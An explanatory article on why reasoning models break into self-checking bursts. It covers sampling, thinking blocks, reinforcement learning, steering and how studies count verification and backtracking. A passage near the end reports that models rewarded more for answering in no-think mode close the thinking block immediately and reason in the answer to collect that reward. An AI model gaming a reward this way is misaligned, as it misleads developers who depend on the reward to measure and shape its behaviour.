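# Why reasoning models break into long self-checking after doubt or error

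## How reasoning models think in text

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long line of thought before it answers. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, in 2024, but kept its line of thought hidden. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was the first highly capable model whose thinking anyone could read, as Marjanović, Patel and colleagues point out in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). For most of that text the model works on the problem, but every so often it stops, writes "wait" or "hmm", and goes back over something it has already written.

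One of their examples is a primary-school sum. A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, so how many bolts does it take in all? R1 gets to 3 within a few lines. Then it writes "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here", reworks the sum, and gets 3 again. It checks whether "half that much" could mean half of something else, then tries one more reading, and gets 3 both times before stopping. A burst is a stretch like this, in which checks or revisions follow one another closely. Researchers still dispute why bursts begin where they do, and the dispute is hard to follow without some idea of how these models produce text, how developers train them, and how researchers look inside them.

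### Tokens and sampling

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A setting called the temperature controls how often sampling departs from the most likely token. Marjanović and colleagues ran R1 at a temperature of 0.6. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) used the same temperature for three other models and sampled four separate solutions to each problem. Because sampling is random, the same model may write "wait" in one solution but not at the same point in the next, so a single example is weak evidence.

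The model also can't delete a token once it has written it, so it can correct a false statement only by writing more text that overrules it. Every later prediction depends on the tokens already written, so after a "wait", whatever led the model to write it, the model is far more likely to recheck the last step than to go on to the next.

### The thinking block

Writing out intermediate steps before an answer is called chain of thought. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it began as the prompting trick of asking a model to think step by step. The steps help because each result, once written, becomes part of the input for what follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning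 immediately answers "a sugar cube" and then defends that answer line by line. A reasoning model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues, and chooses the coffee bean.

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought in a thinking block, set off by opening and closing markers, and then writes the answer for the user. Lambert compares two DeepSeek models by asking each for a short poem about a goldfish. V3, an ordinary model, starts on the poem immediately. R1, a reasoning model, first writes several paragraphs about bowls, fins, sunlight and rhyme schemes, and then the poem. On hard problems the thinking block can run to thousands of tokens. The full text of a model's reasoning on one problem is called its trace.

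Some models, called hybrid models, can work with or without a thinking block. *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark for these models, defines a thinking mode as a control on how many tokens the model may use for its chain of thought. The simplest version has two settings, think and no-think. In *When2Think* (2026), the no-think setting puts the closing marker directly after the opening marker, so the thinking block is empty and the model goes on to the answer.

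Hybrids are useful for research because both modes run on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. According to *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B are hybrids, whereas the Think and Instruct versions of OLMo 3.1 have separate weights. A difference between the OLMo versions could therefore come from either their training or the presence of a thinking block.

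A model in no-think mode can still work through a problem step by step in the answer itself, as *HyperThink* (2026) notes. Some self-checking also remains. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) counted 113 reflective tokens in the no-think answers of the hybrid Qwen3-8B on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, and none in the answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode.

### How developers train them

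Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Given the same opening, Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages of training, produces two sentences on Bush's terms of office.

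Few developers publish the data they use at each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one family of models from beginning to end. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A much shorter mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens then concentrated on mathematics, code and question answering, and a further stage adapted the model to long documents. The team deliberately included thinking traces in the mid-training mix to prepare the model for later training. Even a "base" model may therefore have been trained on a good deal of written-out reasoning, which matters a lot when tracing where a habit came from.

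Developers next fine-tune the model on reasoning traces. They collect problems with worked solutions and train the model to make each token of those solutions more probable. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this as imitation, in which the model copies an expert's trace as well as the expert's answer. The expert is very often another model, and the procedure is then called distillation. A strong "teacher" writes the traces, and a "student", usually smaller, learns to reproduce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions work that produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 such examples. A student picks up its teacher's phrases, such as "wait", along with its methods.

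Between fine-tuning and the final stage of training, many developers add preference tuning, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. According to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical handbook on training, fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste as scored by a learned judge, and the final stage teaches judgment by using a program to check the result.

That final stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. If the task is to add up the primes below 20, an attempt that ends in 77 gets a reward and any other gets nothing. Training then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more probable, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times over the same problems. Some developers add small rewards for correct formatting or penalties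 for excessive length, but the main reward depends only on the final answer. A "wait" that caught a serious error therefore gets the same credit as one that rechecked a correct sum for the third time, as long as both traces reach the right answer.

Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning is now the dominant way to train reasoning models, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers can also skip the fine-tuning and apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model. This approach, called zero-RL, is the closest they have to a clean test of what the reward alone can produce.

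DeepSeek did this first, and called the result R1-Zero. It reasoned well but was hard to read and switched between languages. To make R1, the company fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples, including some of R1-Zero's own traces after filtering and human correction, and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 more reasoning examples. It then fine-tuned the original base model on these and 200,000 examples of other kinds, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. Patterns that emerged in one round of reinforcement learning thus became text for the next model to imitate. For this reason, Marjanović and colleagues warn against assuming that R1 discovered its humanlike patterns by itself.

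### Activations, probes and steering

The text is only the visible part of the model's processing. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model represents it as a list of numbers, typically several thousand, called activations. One can think of the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where nearby points tend to stand for similar things.

A direction in that space is a consistent way of moving through it. To find one, researchers usually gather two sets of examples that differ in the property of interest, average the activations in each set, and subtract one average from the other. For example, Cheng and colleagues stopped their models after each proposed answer and had them complete a sentence rating their confidence from 0 to 9. They used the difference between the average activations at 100 high-confidence points and 100 low-confidence points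 as their confidence direction.

Researchers can study a model's activations by reading them or by changing them. To read them, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that takes in activations and predicts some property, such as whether the answer the model has just written is correct. Hu and colleagues report that probes can predict correctness, and that the information sits in particular layers. Changing the activations is called steering. Researchers add or subtract a chosen direction while the model is writing and observe the effect. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) steered two models distilled from R1 using a direction for backtracking. Adding it made the models go back on their steps more often, and subtracting it made them do so less.

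A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. Steering shows that pushing the model along the direction can change its behaviour, but the experimenter supplies that push. The model may never move that way on its own, or may do so for other reasons. Steering is also less dependable than early results suggested. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that its effect varies widely with the concept, prompt wording, dataset and layer.

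### A slip in base 7

Here is a short invented trace for the problem 6 + 3 in base 7, where the only digits are 0 to 6 and "10" means seven.

| What the model writes | What kind of step it is |
|---|---|
| 6 + 3 = 9, so the answer is 9. | A first answer, given too quickly |
| Wait, this is base 7. The digits only go up to 6, so 9 can't be right. | Verification: a check on the stated result, which finds an error |
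| Let me redo that. Nine is one seven with two left over, so in base 7 it's 12. | Backtracking: the model drops the earlier step and replaces it |
| Check: 1 × 7 + 2 = 9, and 6 + 3 = 9. Good. | Verification again, and this time it finds nothing wrong |
| The answer is 12. | The final answer, after the thinking block has closed |

"Wait" is a revision marker here, one of a few words, including "hmm" and "actually", that often open a check or a revision. Reflection is any step in which the model comments on, checks or revises its own reasoning, including verification and backtracking. The check that led to a new result is a corrective check, and the one that ended in "Good" is a confirmatory check. Real traces are messier, and researchers sort them by several schemes that do not always agree.

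The trigger for this checking is whatever in the model's computation made "wait" a probable next token at that point. Nobody had objected to the 9, and no calculator had returned a different number. The model could have closed the thinking block and given 9 as its answer.

One explanation is that the model internally estimates whether its current path will succeed and starts checking when the estimate drops. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) reports a direction in Qwen3-8B that behaves like such an estimate. The other explanation is that self-checking is a habit learned from training text, so the model writes "wait" where the traces it learned from tended to have it. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) supports this view by tracing the word through the training histories of open models. Both explanations could be true, since a model could learn the word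 from text and still use an internal signal to decide when to write it.

Three predictions help tell the possible explanations apart. If bursts come from a sense of failure, they should follow real mistakes more often than correct steps. If the checking is effective, it should sometimes change the answer, as it did with the 9 but not with the robe. If a single signal causes all of it, verification and backtracking should start under the same internal conditions, and steering that signal should affect both.

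## Kinds of self-checking and how they are counted

To test any of these predictions, a researcher first has to decide which parts of a trace count as verification and which as backtracking. Research groups decide this differently, which greatly changes the count. Verification and backtracking together make up about a twentieth of a model's steps by one method, while reflection makes up a third or more by another.

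### How researchers sort the steps

Later schemes often start from four behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues described in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), a study of what lets a model improve by training on its own solutions. The four are verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (splitting a problem into smaller ones) and backward chaining (starting from the desired result and working back). The last two are ways of planning rather than reflection, and a model can do both without going back over what it has written.

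Ordinary calculation falls outside all four, so the list can't directly give self-checking's share of a whole trace. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, built on it to produce a scheme in which every step gets one of four labels:

- **Propose**: the model raises a new idea, a hypothesis or an alternative path.
- **Deduce**: it carries out a calculation or draws a direct inference from what it has just established.
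- **Verify**: it pauses to double-check a calculation or a condition, or asks whether its current path makes sense, without giving that path up.
- **Backtrack**: it explicitly recognises an error or a dead end, rejects the current path and goes back.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled the steps. It received two consecutive steps at a time and labelled the later one, with extra rules for hard cases. One rule was to judge only the action in the current step. Li and colleagues added this because even strong models sometimes gave the current step the previous step's label. The other rule separates Propose from Deduce by whether the step changes direction. "Perhaps", "alternatively" and "what if" are signs of Propose, while "thus", "so" and bare formulas are signs of Deduce.

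In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first separate reflective steps from all other steps. A step is reflective only if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning and checks, criticises or revises it, so "I should check" qualifies but a line of algebra doesn't. They then divide the reflective steps into rechecks and rethinks. In a recheck, the model tests something it has already stated, for example by recomputing it, substituting it back into an equation or trying a few cases. In a rethink, the model reconsiders its strategy by dropping a plan, proposing another method or reframing the problem.

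Recheck and rethink divide self-checking differently from verification and backtracking. Under Li and colleagues' rules, finding and correcting an addition error is a Backtrack, because the model rejects something it wrote. Under Long and colleagues' rules, it is a recheck, because the model was testing a result and its strategy hasn't changed. If the model writes "alternatively, I could use coordinates" when nothing has gone wrong, Long and colleagues would call this a rethink, and Li and colleagues would call it a Propose.

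Other papers divide these behaviours differently. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks strategy switching separately from backtracking and self-verification. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compares nine behaviours across models. One is self-correction, in which the model revises an earlier step or claim, but none is specifically for checks that find nothing wrong.

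### One passage under two schemes

Here is a short invented passage for the problem "How many whole numbers from 1 to 60 are multiples of 4 or 6?", labelled by each scheme's published rules.

| What the model writes | Li and colleagues | Long and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| There are 15 multiples of 4 and 10 multiples of 6, so the answer is 25. | Deduce | Not reflective |
| Wait, let me check those two counts. | Verify | Recheck, confirmatory |
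| 60 / 4 = 15 and 60 / 6 = 10. | Deduce | Not reflective |
| No, 25 is wrong. I counted the five multiples of 12 twice, so it's 20. | Backtrack | Recheck, corrective |
| Perhaps I should try another method and count the numbers that neither 4 nor 6 divides. | Propose | Rethink |

Li and colleagues' scheme gives one verification and one backtrack. Long and colleagues' scheme gives two rechecks and one rethink, and the rethink is a different sentence from the backtrack. Someone comparing the two studies might conclude that one model checks more and the other backtracks more, even though the text is identical.

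Neither scheme counts the two divisions in the third row as checking, though they are plainly part of the check. Long and colleagues exclude any step that is mainly calculation, and Li and colleagues' labeller has to ignore that the previous sentence announced a check. A check with one sentence of announcement and ten lines of recalculation could therefore count as a single step of checking, so both schemes probably understate how much of a trace is checking.

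### What Long and colleagues counted

Long and colleagues ran four reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from MATH500, the AMC (an American school competition) and the 2024 and 2025 AIME (the harder competition that follows the AMC). They split each trace into steps at line breaks and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify each step as reflective or not. Across the models and benchmarks, reflective steps often approached or exceeded a third of all steps.

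In all four models, the share of reflection was highest on MATH500, even though its problems are easier than those in the AIME. Long and colleagues conclude that the frequency of reflection doesn't reliably track difficulty. But they measured shares, and traces on hard problems are much longer. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,939 tokens on MATH500 and 14,605 on the 2024 AIME, so it could easily have reflected more often per problem on the AIME while spending a smaller part of each trace on reflection. The result is still some evidence against the idea that models reflect mainly when they are struggling with a problem.

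GPT-5 then sorted the reflective steps by type, this time using the surrounding steps as context. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up about 40–58% of reflections, with the larger shares on AMC and MATH500. About 85–95% of those rechecks were confirmatory, on both easy and hard benchmarks. Confirmatory rechecks also far outnumbered corrective ones in the other three models.

GPT-5 could label a recheck corrective only if the earlier result was wrong, the check exposed the error, the model replaced the result with a correct one, and no new error crept in. Every other recheck counted as confirmatory, even one that reaffirmed a wrong answer. The 85–95% figure is therefore the share of rechecks that didn't repair an error. It doesn't show that the model was right in 85–95% of the places where it stopped to check, so it can't support the claim that checks begin where there is no mistake.

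A second count in the same paper found a lower share of confirmatory rechecks, around 70%. It came from a later experiment, for which Long and colleagues collected about 10,000 rechecks on older AIME and AMC problems. GPT-5 was again the labeller, but a recheck now counted as corrective if it identified an error or corrected a result, which is an easier test to meet. GPT-5 also judged a whole window of text around the start of each recheck, and the team discarded unclear cases. Long and colleagues don't say how much of the gap between the counts comes from the rules and how much from the problems. Most rechecks are confirmatory by either count, but the corrective share could be anywhere from one in twenty to nearly one in three.

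To test GPT-5's labels, a human expert labeled 1,000 of the reflective steps. The expert found 518 rethinks, 428 confirmatory rechecks and 54 corrective ones, so 89% of the rechecks were confirmatory. GPT-5's label matched the expert's on 88.7% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.81. In 89 of the 113 disagreements, GPT-5 did not assign a type. It mixed up corrective and confirmatory rechecks only twice.

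This is good evidence for the split between types but much weaker evidence for the headline figure of a third. The expert saw only steps that GPT-5 had already labeled reflective, so the test couldn't reveal any that GPT-5 had missed.

### Counting words

The easiest way to count self-checking is to search for words associated with it. In its own study of R1, DeepSeek counted occurrences of ten such words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". In the passage about multiples of 4 and 6, "wait" and "check" appear in one sentence and "wrong" in another, so this search would find both rechecks. But the matches alone don't distinguish a check from a correction, and the search would miss the proposal to try another method, which contains none of the ten words.

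Other groups use other lists. Kou and colleagues applied several of them to their own traces and found that the size of an effect depended heavily on which list they used. During a zero-RL run of OLMo 3, the rate of reflective words nearly doubled by DeepSeek's list, from 13.7 to 25.8 per 1,000 tokens. By SimpleRL-Zoo's seven keywords, it rose more than fivefold, from 15.1 to 84.0. Kou and colleagues also note that one published dictionary for measuring a model's doubt doesn't contain "wait".

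The listed words often don't signal reflection. "But" and "however" appear in ordinary mathematical arguments, and even "wait" is unreliable. Experts judged only 2 of 27 uses of "wait" in text from OLMo 3's pretraining stage to be reflective. After mid-training, when the model had seen thinking traces, they judged 15 of 27 to be reflective. Late in the zero-RL run, the model also wrote lines such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restates an already correct value.

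Word lists also miss self-checking phrased in words they don't include. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, a model that Nvidia fine-tuned on R1's traces, hardly ever writes "wait" and instead opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps". Counting only "wait" would make it seem to have learned almost none of R1's self-checking.

The unit of counting adds another difficulty. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) had models predict the products of chemical reactions and counted the traces that contained at least one phrase from a fixed list of backtracking phrases. Every Qwen3-8B trace contained one, compared with only 11% of the traces that the larger model Kimi K3 wrote as training material. The list includes "alternatively", which Li and colleagues treat as a sign of Propose, so this count of backtracking includes changes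 of direction that were not prompted by an error. Kimi K3 was also given the correct product and asked for concise traces in a fixed format, so 11% is a poor guide to how it normally reasons. Aneesh and colleagues call the count a surface measure and use it only to compare conditions.

Counting whole traces also treats a response with one correction the same as a response with forty, whoever does the labelling. Nyandwi and colleagues had GPT-4o judge entire traces and found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of responses from thinking models, against 3–15% from the comparison models. Longer traces have more chances to contain a correction, so some of this difference may come from length alone.

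Still, a word count is exactly repeatable, and researchers can run it on millions of tokens. This makes it suitable for tracing one word through a model's training history, as Kou and colleagues do. They say explicitly that they are measuring a word and that a model can reflect without writing it.

### Language-model judges and human experts

A language model that labels steps, usually called an LLM judge, can recognise a check even when it doesn't open with any of the usual words. It can also tell a check from a correction if it is given enough of the trace. Long and colleagues gave GPT-5 several later steps, so it could detect whether a result changed. Li and colleagues gave their judge only two steps, so it had to identify backtracking mostly from the reasoning model's wording.

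More worryingly, a judge's mistakes may not be spread evenly. Kou and colleagues tested this with a blind audit of 60 sentences, some from OLMo 3 before reinforcement learning and some from late in its zero-RL run. Ten annotators with PhD-level training discussed each sentence as a panel, without seeing any suggested answer, and agreed on whether it revised something the model had written earlier. Two LLM judges labelled the same sentences. Because the team had sampled some kinds of sentence more heavily than others, they weighted the results to estimate the share of all sentences that were revisions.

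| Who labelled the sentences | Revisions before reinforcement learning | Revisions late in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |

Revisions became about twelve times as common according to the experts' labels, and gpt-oss-20b's labels show much the same rise. Revisions became half as common according to Qwen2.5-7B's labels, even though its agreement with the panel on individual sentences was respectable, with a kappa of 0.64 against 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b. Its errors were concentrated in the early sentences, where it labelled many things as revisions that the experts did not. A single agreement score doesn't show where the errors are, so someone who checked only the score might have reported the trend backwards.

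The experts' figure of 15.9% is also imprecise because it is based on so few sentences. Its 95% interval runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. Even the low end is above 1.3%, so the rise looks real, but its size is very uncertain.

Correcting for Qwen2.5-7B's bias wouldn't be simple, because the judge over-counted revisions in one of Kou and colleagues' audits and badly under-counted them in another. In the audit where it under-counted, the researchers had inserted a word such as "wait" before each of 40 passages, and the judge identified only about 27% of the revisions that the panel found.

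Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and stronger judges seem to do better. When Nyandwi and colleagues manually checked 120 traces, they agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of 720 yes-or-no decisions. On self-correction, GPT-4o and three other judges reached kappas between 0.53 and 0.82. The audit is a reason to distrust a trend between two models, or two stages of training, unless somebody has checked the judge on both. It is not a reason to dismiss Long and colleagues' results, because they rest on the much stronger GPT-5.

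High agreement can also hide poor performance on rare labels. A human check of 200 random steps matched Li and colleagues' judge 92.5% of the time. Verify and Backtrack together make up less than 5% of their steps, so the sample would contain fewer than ten of them, and the judge could have mislabeled them all and still scored 92.5%.

Human labels are the standard for testing the other methods, but they are slow to produce, so there are always few of them. Long and colleagues used a single expert, and Kou and colleagues' panel recorded one agreed label per sentence, so neither study shows how often experts working separately would disagree. Like labels from judges and word lists, expert labels are also based only on the text, so they can't show what triggered a check.

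### Whether verification and backtracking dominate

Verification and backtracking, which are often said to dominate these models' reasoning, make up nearly all reflective steps almost by definition. Long and colleagues count a step as reflective only if it checks the model's reasoning (a recheck) or revises it (a rethink). Neither type clearly outweighs the other, since rechecks are 40–58% of Qwen3-8B's reflections.

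Verification and backtracking make up a small share of all steps in the only count that labels every step. Li and colleagues took 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 from gpt-oss-120b on the same mathematics problems and split them into steps of roughly one sentence each, which gave 25,978 steps for R1 and 11,316 for gpt-oss-120b. Of R1's steps, 62.0% were Deduce and 33.3% were Propose, which leaves 4.7% for Verify and Backtrack combined. The combined share for gpt-oss-120b was 2.9%. These estimates may be low, because Li and colleagues kept only traces that reached the correct answer, and traces that fail might well contain more backtracking. But even if the shares were several times higher, verification and backtracking would still be much less common than deduction.

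Most of the difference between 4.7% and Long and colleagues' figure of a third probably comes from Propose. Adding Propose to Verify and Backtrack gives 38% for R1 and about 25% for gpt-oss-120b, roughly in line with a third. The comparison is rough because many proposals don't comment on the model's own reasoning, and the two groups studied different models and divided their traces differently. Still, it suggests that the two groups disagree less about what is in the traces than about whether thinking of another approach is a form of self-checking.

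Corrections are rare by all of these counts. If a third of steps are reflective and the human expert's proportions hold, about one step in six is a recheck, and fewer than one step in fifty is a recheck that corrects an error. Explaining what triggers self-checking therefore mostly means explaining checks that leave the result unchanged.

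## Short answers, long bursts, and what tips a model from one to the other

Reasoning models give short answers by default only in some settings. Most answer a yes/no question with little more than the yes or no when the thinking block is switched off. With it on, Qwen3-8B averages more than 4,000 tokens per problem even on MATH500, and some small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reason at length about which city is a country's capital. Models write out their working on open-ended mathematics problems whether the block is on or off.

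A model can write pages of algebra without once going back over it, so a long response doesn't have to contain a burst. Why a response is long and why a model starts checking are therefore partly separate questions.

### What no-think mode removes

In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the hybrid model Qwen3-8B in both modes on MATH500, the 2024 AIME and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They counted reflective words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" across all the responses.

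| Benchmark | Mode | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflective words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | No-think | 82.9% | 958 | 646 |
| MATH500 | Think | 92.8% | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| AIME 2024 | No-think | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| AIME 2024 | Think | 63.3% | 11,394 | 12,184 |
| GPQA | No-think | 47.9% | 1,365 | 616 |
| GPQA | Think | 59.1% | 7,451 | 66,152 |

As in the *Path-Lock Expert* count, some reflective words still appear in Qwen3-8B's no-think answers, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote none. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also averaged 1,729 tokens on the AIME, less than half of Qwen3-8B's no-think average. In one example, a geometry problem about a triangle inscribed in a circle, Qwen3-8B in no-think mode works through numbered steps, writes "Wait — this is not correct", continues, and answers 51. In think mode, it correctly answers 113.

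Switching thinking off removes nearly all of the visible checking but leaves much of the working. On the AIME, responses with thinking on are less than three times as long as those with it off but contain 66 times as many reflective words, so those words are about 24 times as frequent.

Wang and colleagues also used gpt-oss-20b to judge no-think responses from three Qwen3 models, and it classified 92–100% of them as containing reasoning. The judge counted any chain of thought in the visible answer, so this figure is not a rate of self-checking. The prompt for the triangle problem also includes an instruction to reason step by step.

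Reflection seems to leak into no-think mode because of training on long traces. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model on R1's traces, on short solutions, or on a mixture of the two, using 80,000 examples each. On MATH500, the copy trained only on short solutions averaged 430 tokens and wrote no reflective words. The copy trained on the mixture averaged 2,971 tokens in no-think mode and wrote 64,622 reflective words, compared with 105,655 in think mode. On the AIME, the same copy averaged only 854 tokens in no-think mode and wrote a single reflective word. The AIME is harder, so the leak should have been larger there if difficulty alone caused it.

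The order and mix of the training data also make a big difference. With 20,000 examples, training on R1's traces first and the mixture afterwards cut no-think responses on MATH500 from 2,214 tokens to 870. A recipe based on this and other findings, such as the benefit of more no-think examples, reduced the number of "wait"s on MATH500 from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy held up in both modes, so most of the leaked "wait"s apparently contributed little to it.

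### How the form of the question matters

The kind of answer a question asks for strongly affects whether a model reasons visibly with thinking off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3. They compared six ways of asking for or suppressing reasoning on two yes/no, two multiple-choice and two open-ended mathematics benchmarks. Gemini-3-Flash ran at its minimal thinking setting because its thinking can't be turned off.

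GPT-5.5 then judged whether the text before each answer contained at least one step of inference. It agreed with human annotators on 98.8% of 600 sampled responses, although a third of those had no text to judge.

| Setting | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 5% | 46% | 99.7% |
| Thinking off, plus an instruction to give no reasoning | 0.1% | 5% | 62% |

These figures count even a single line of algebra, so they don't measure how often models check themselves. They show that short answers are normal for yes/no questions and very unusual for open-ended mathematics, where even a direct instruction to answer briefly fails more than half the time.

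Subject matter explains only part of this. The same problem can get a short response or a long one depending on how much of the answer the question supplies. Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers from two broad knowledge tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and rewrote them for Qwen3-32B. In the original form, 87% of responses contained visible inference. When the question proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, the rate fell to 37%, and accuracy was almost unchanged (78% to 79%). When the question gave no options, the rate was 90% and accuracy fell to 53%.

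On MMLU, Qwen3-32B wrote out its working more often in the subjects where it scored higher. It did so on 60% of science and mathematics questions, where it scored 91%, and on 4% of humanities questions, where it scored 72%. Writing out the working may partly explain the higher score. Still, the pattern looks at least as much like a learned response to questions that call for working as a reaction to expected failure.

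Models lose accuracy on open-ended problems when they are forced to be brief. Telling them to give no reasoning lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. In a harsher test, Lei and colleagues began the model's response with "The answer is", so that it had to commit immediately. The mean accuracy of four models on open-ended problems fell from 84% to 33%. The written steps clearly help these models reach the answer, whether or not the checks among them do.

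### Training that turns one mode into the other

A model's responses can also go from short to long during training, even when the thinking block stays empty. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) further trained three hybrid models in no-think mode only, using reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and distillation in which the model learns from itself. They tested the resulting versions on 120 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each. Many versions improved a lot, but their responses also became longer and more like think-mode traces.

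To find out how much of the improvement depended on this drift, they computed the difference between the models' average activations in think-mode and no-think responses. They steered the original model in no-think mode by adding this difference to its activations, and subtracted it from the trained versions' activations to undo their drift. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Average tokens | Marker words per 1,000 tokens |
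|---|---|---|---|
| No-think | 17.8% | 4,268 | 3.1 |
| No-think after reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 9,293 | 11.9 |
| No-think with the strongest steering | 45.1% | 14,587 | 17.8 |
| Think | 55.7% | 17,782 | 18.3 |

The marker words here come from a list of 24 words that includes "since" and "note" as well as "wait". Words on this list are about six times as frequent in think mode as in no-think mode. Words on Wang and colleagues' narrower list were 24 times as frequent, but the problems were also different.

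Steering alone reproduced at least 92% of the best trained version's accuracy gain on all three models. Subtracting the direction from the nine versions that had improved and moved towards think mode removed an average of 55% of their accuracy gain and 64% of their gain in marker words. Liu and Honavar conclude that between 42% and 79% of each version's improvement depended on reasoning the model could already do in think mode.

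Subtracting the direction made the models repeat themselves more, but 91% of the accuracy loss remained among responses that ended normally. Subtracting a random direction left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that the loss wasn't just damage that subtracting any direction would cause. Two versions had got worse in training and drifted away from think mode, and reversing their drift made them more accurate.

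Stronger steering gradually lengthened Qwen3-8B's average response, from 4,940 tokens at the weakest setting to 14,587 at the strongest. Individual responses may also lengthen gradually, or each may be either short or long, with stronger steering making more of them long. The average would rise smoothly in both cases. The experiment can't show when in a response the long reasoning starts, because the steering direction is an average over whole responses and is applied to every token.

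Answers can be long even before extra training. One of the three models, MiniCPM4.1-8B, averaged 10,268 tokens in no-think mode on these problems, although nearly a third of its responses got stuck in repetition.

Some researchers train models to choose between think and no-think modes, with a higher reward for correct answers in no-think mode. Liu and Honavar describe how a model can exploit this by closing the thinking block immediately and reasoning in the answer, which still earns the higher reward. In one project without a length limit, no-think responses were nearly as long as think responses. How often such a model chooses no-think mode is therefore a poor measure of how often it answers briefly. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic let users choose between several levels of reasoning effort.

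### Long reasoning can start before any mistake

In some models, a single opening word can trigger long reasoning. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) made three small models distilled from R1 begin their thinking with a given word. After "Okay" or "Alright", the models wrote long traces with frequent verification and backtracking. After "To", they were more likely to work straight through the problem. The choice of opening changed response length by a factor of up to 5.8 and accuracy by up to 20%. A mistake in the working can't explain this, because the model hasn't written any working before the first word.

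When the models chose their own openings, they often picked the less suitable mode. They mostly went straight through arithmetic in unusual number bases, where care helps, and Nguyen and colleagues call this underthinking. Forcing them to start with a word such as "Okay" improved results by up to 60%. Asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, the 8-billion-parameter model began with "First", added the columns, mishandled the carry and gave 116 without checking it. When made to start with "Okay", it converted the numbers to base 10 and back, added the columns directly as well, and got 146 both ways. Although that answer was correct, it then wrote "Wait, let me make sure I didn't make any mistakes" and went through the steps again.

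Questions about capital cities show the opposite problem, overthinking. Here the models tended to reason at length by default, and they did better when made to answer directly. When its response started with "The", the 1.5-billion-parameter model named Athens as the capital of Greece in the first sentence. When its response started with "Okay", it also named Athens early on, but then wavered for several paragraphs and settled on Thessaloniki.

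Nguyen and colleagues trace this to the training data. The distilled models learned from R1's traces, which backtrack, and from solutions by the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3, which mostly don't. Nothing in the training text indicates why a question was paired with one kind of solution rather than the other, so the models may rely on accidental cues.

In a separate experiment that supports the idea, the team trained small models on mathematics problems with solutions in prose or in Python code. Models that saw only one kind of solution for each training problem became very confident about which kind to use on each new problem, and they found fewer correct answers over many attempts. Models that saw both kinds for each problem kept using both.

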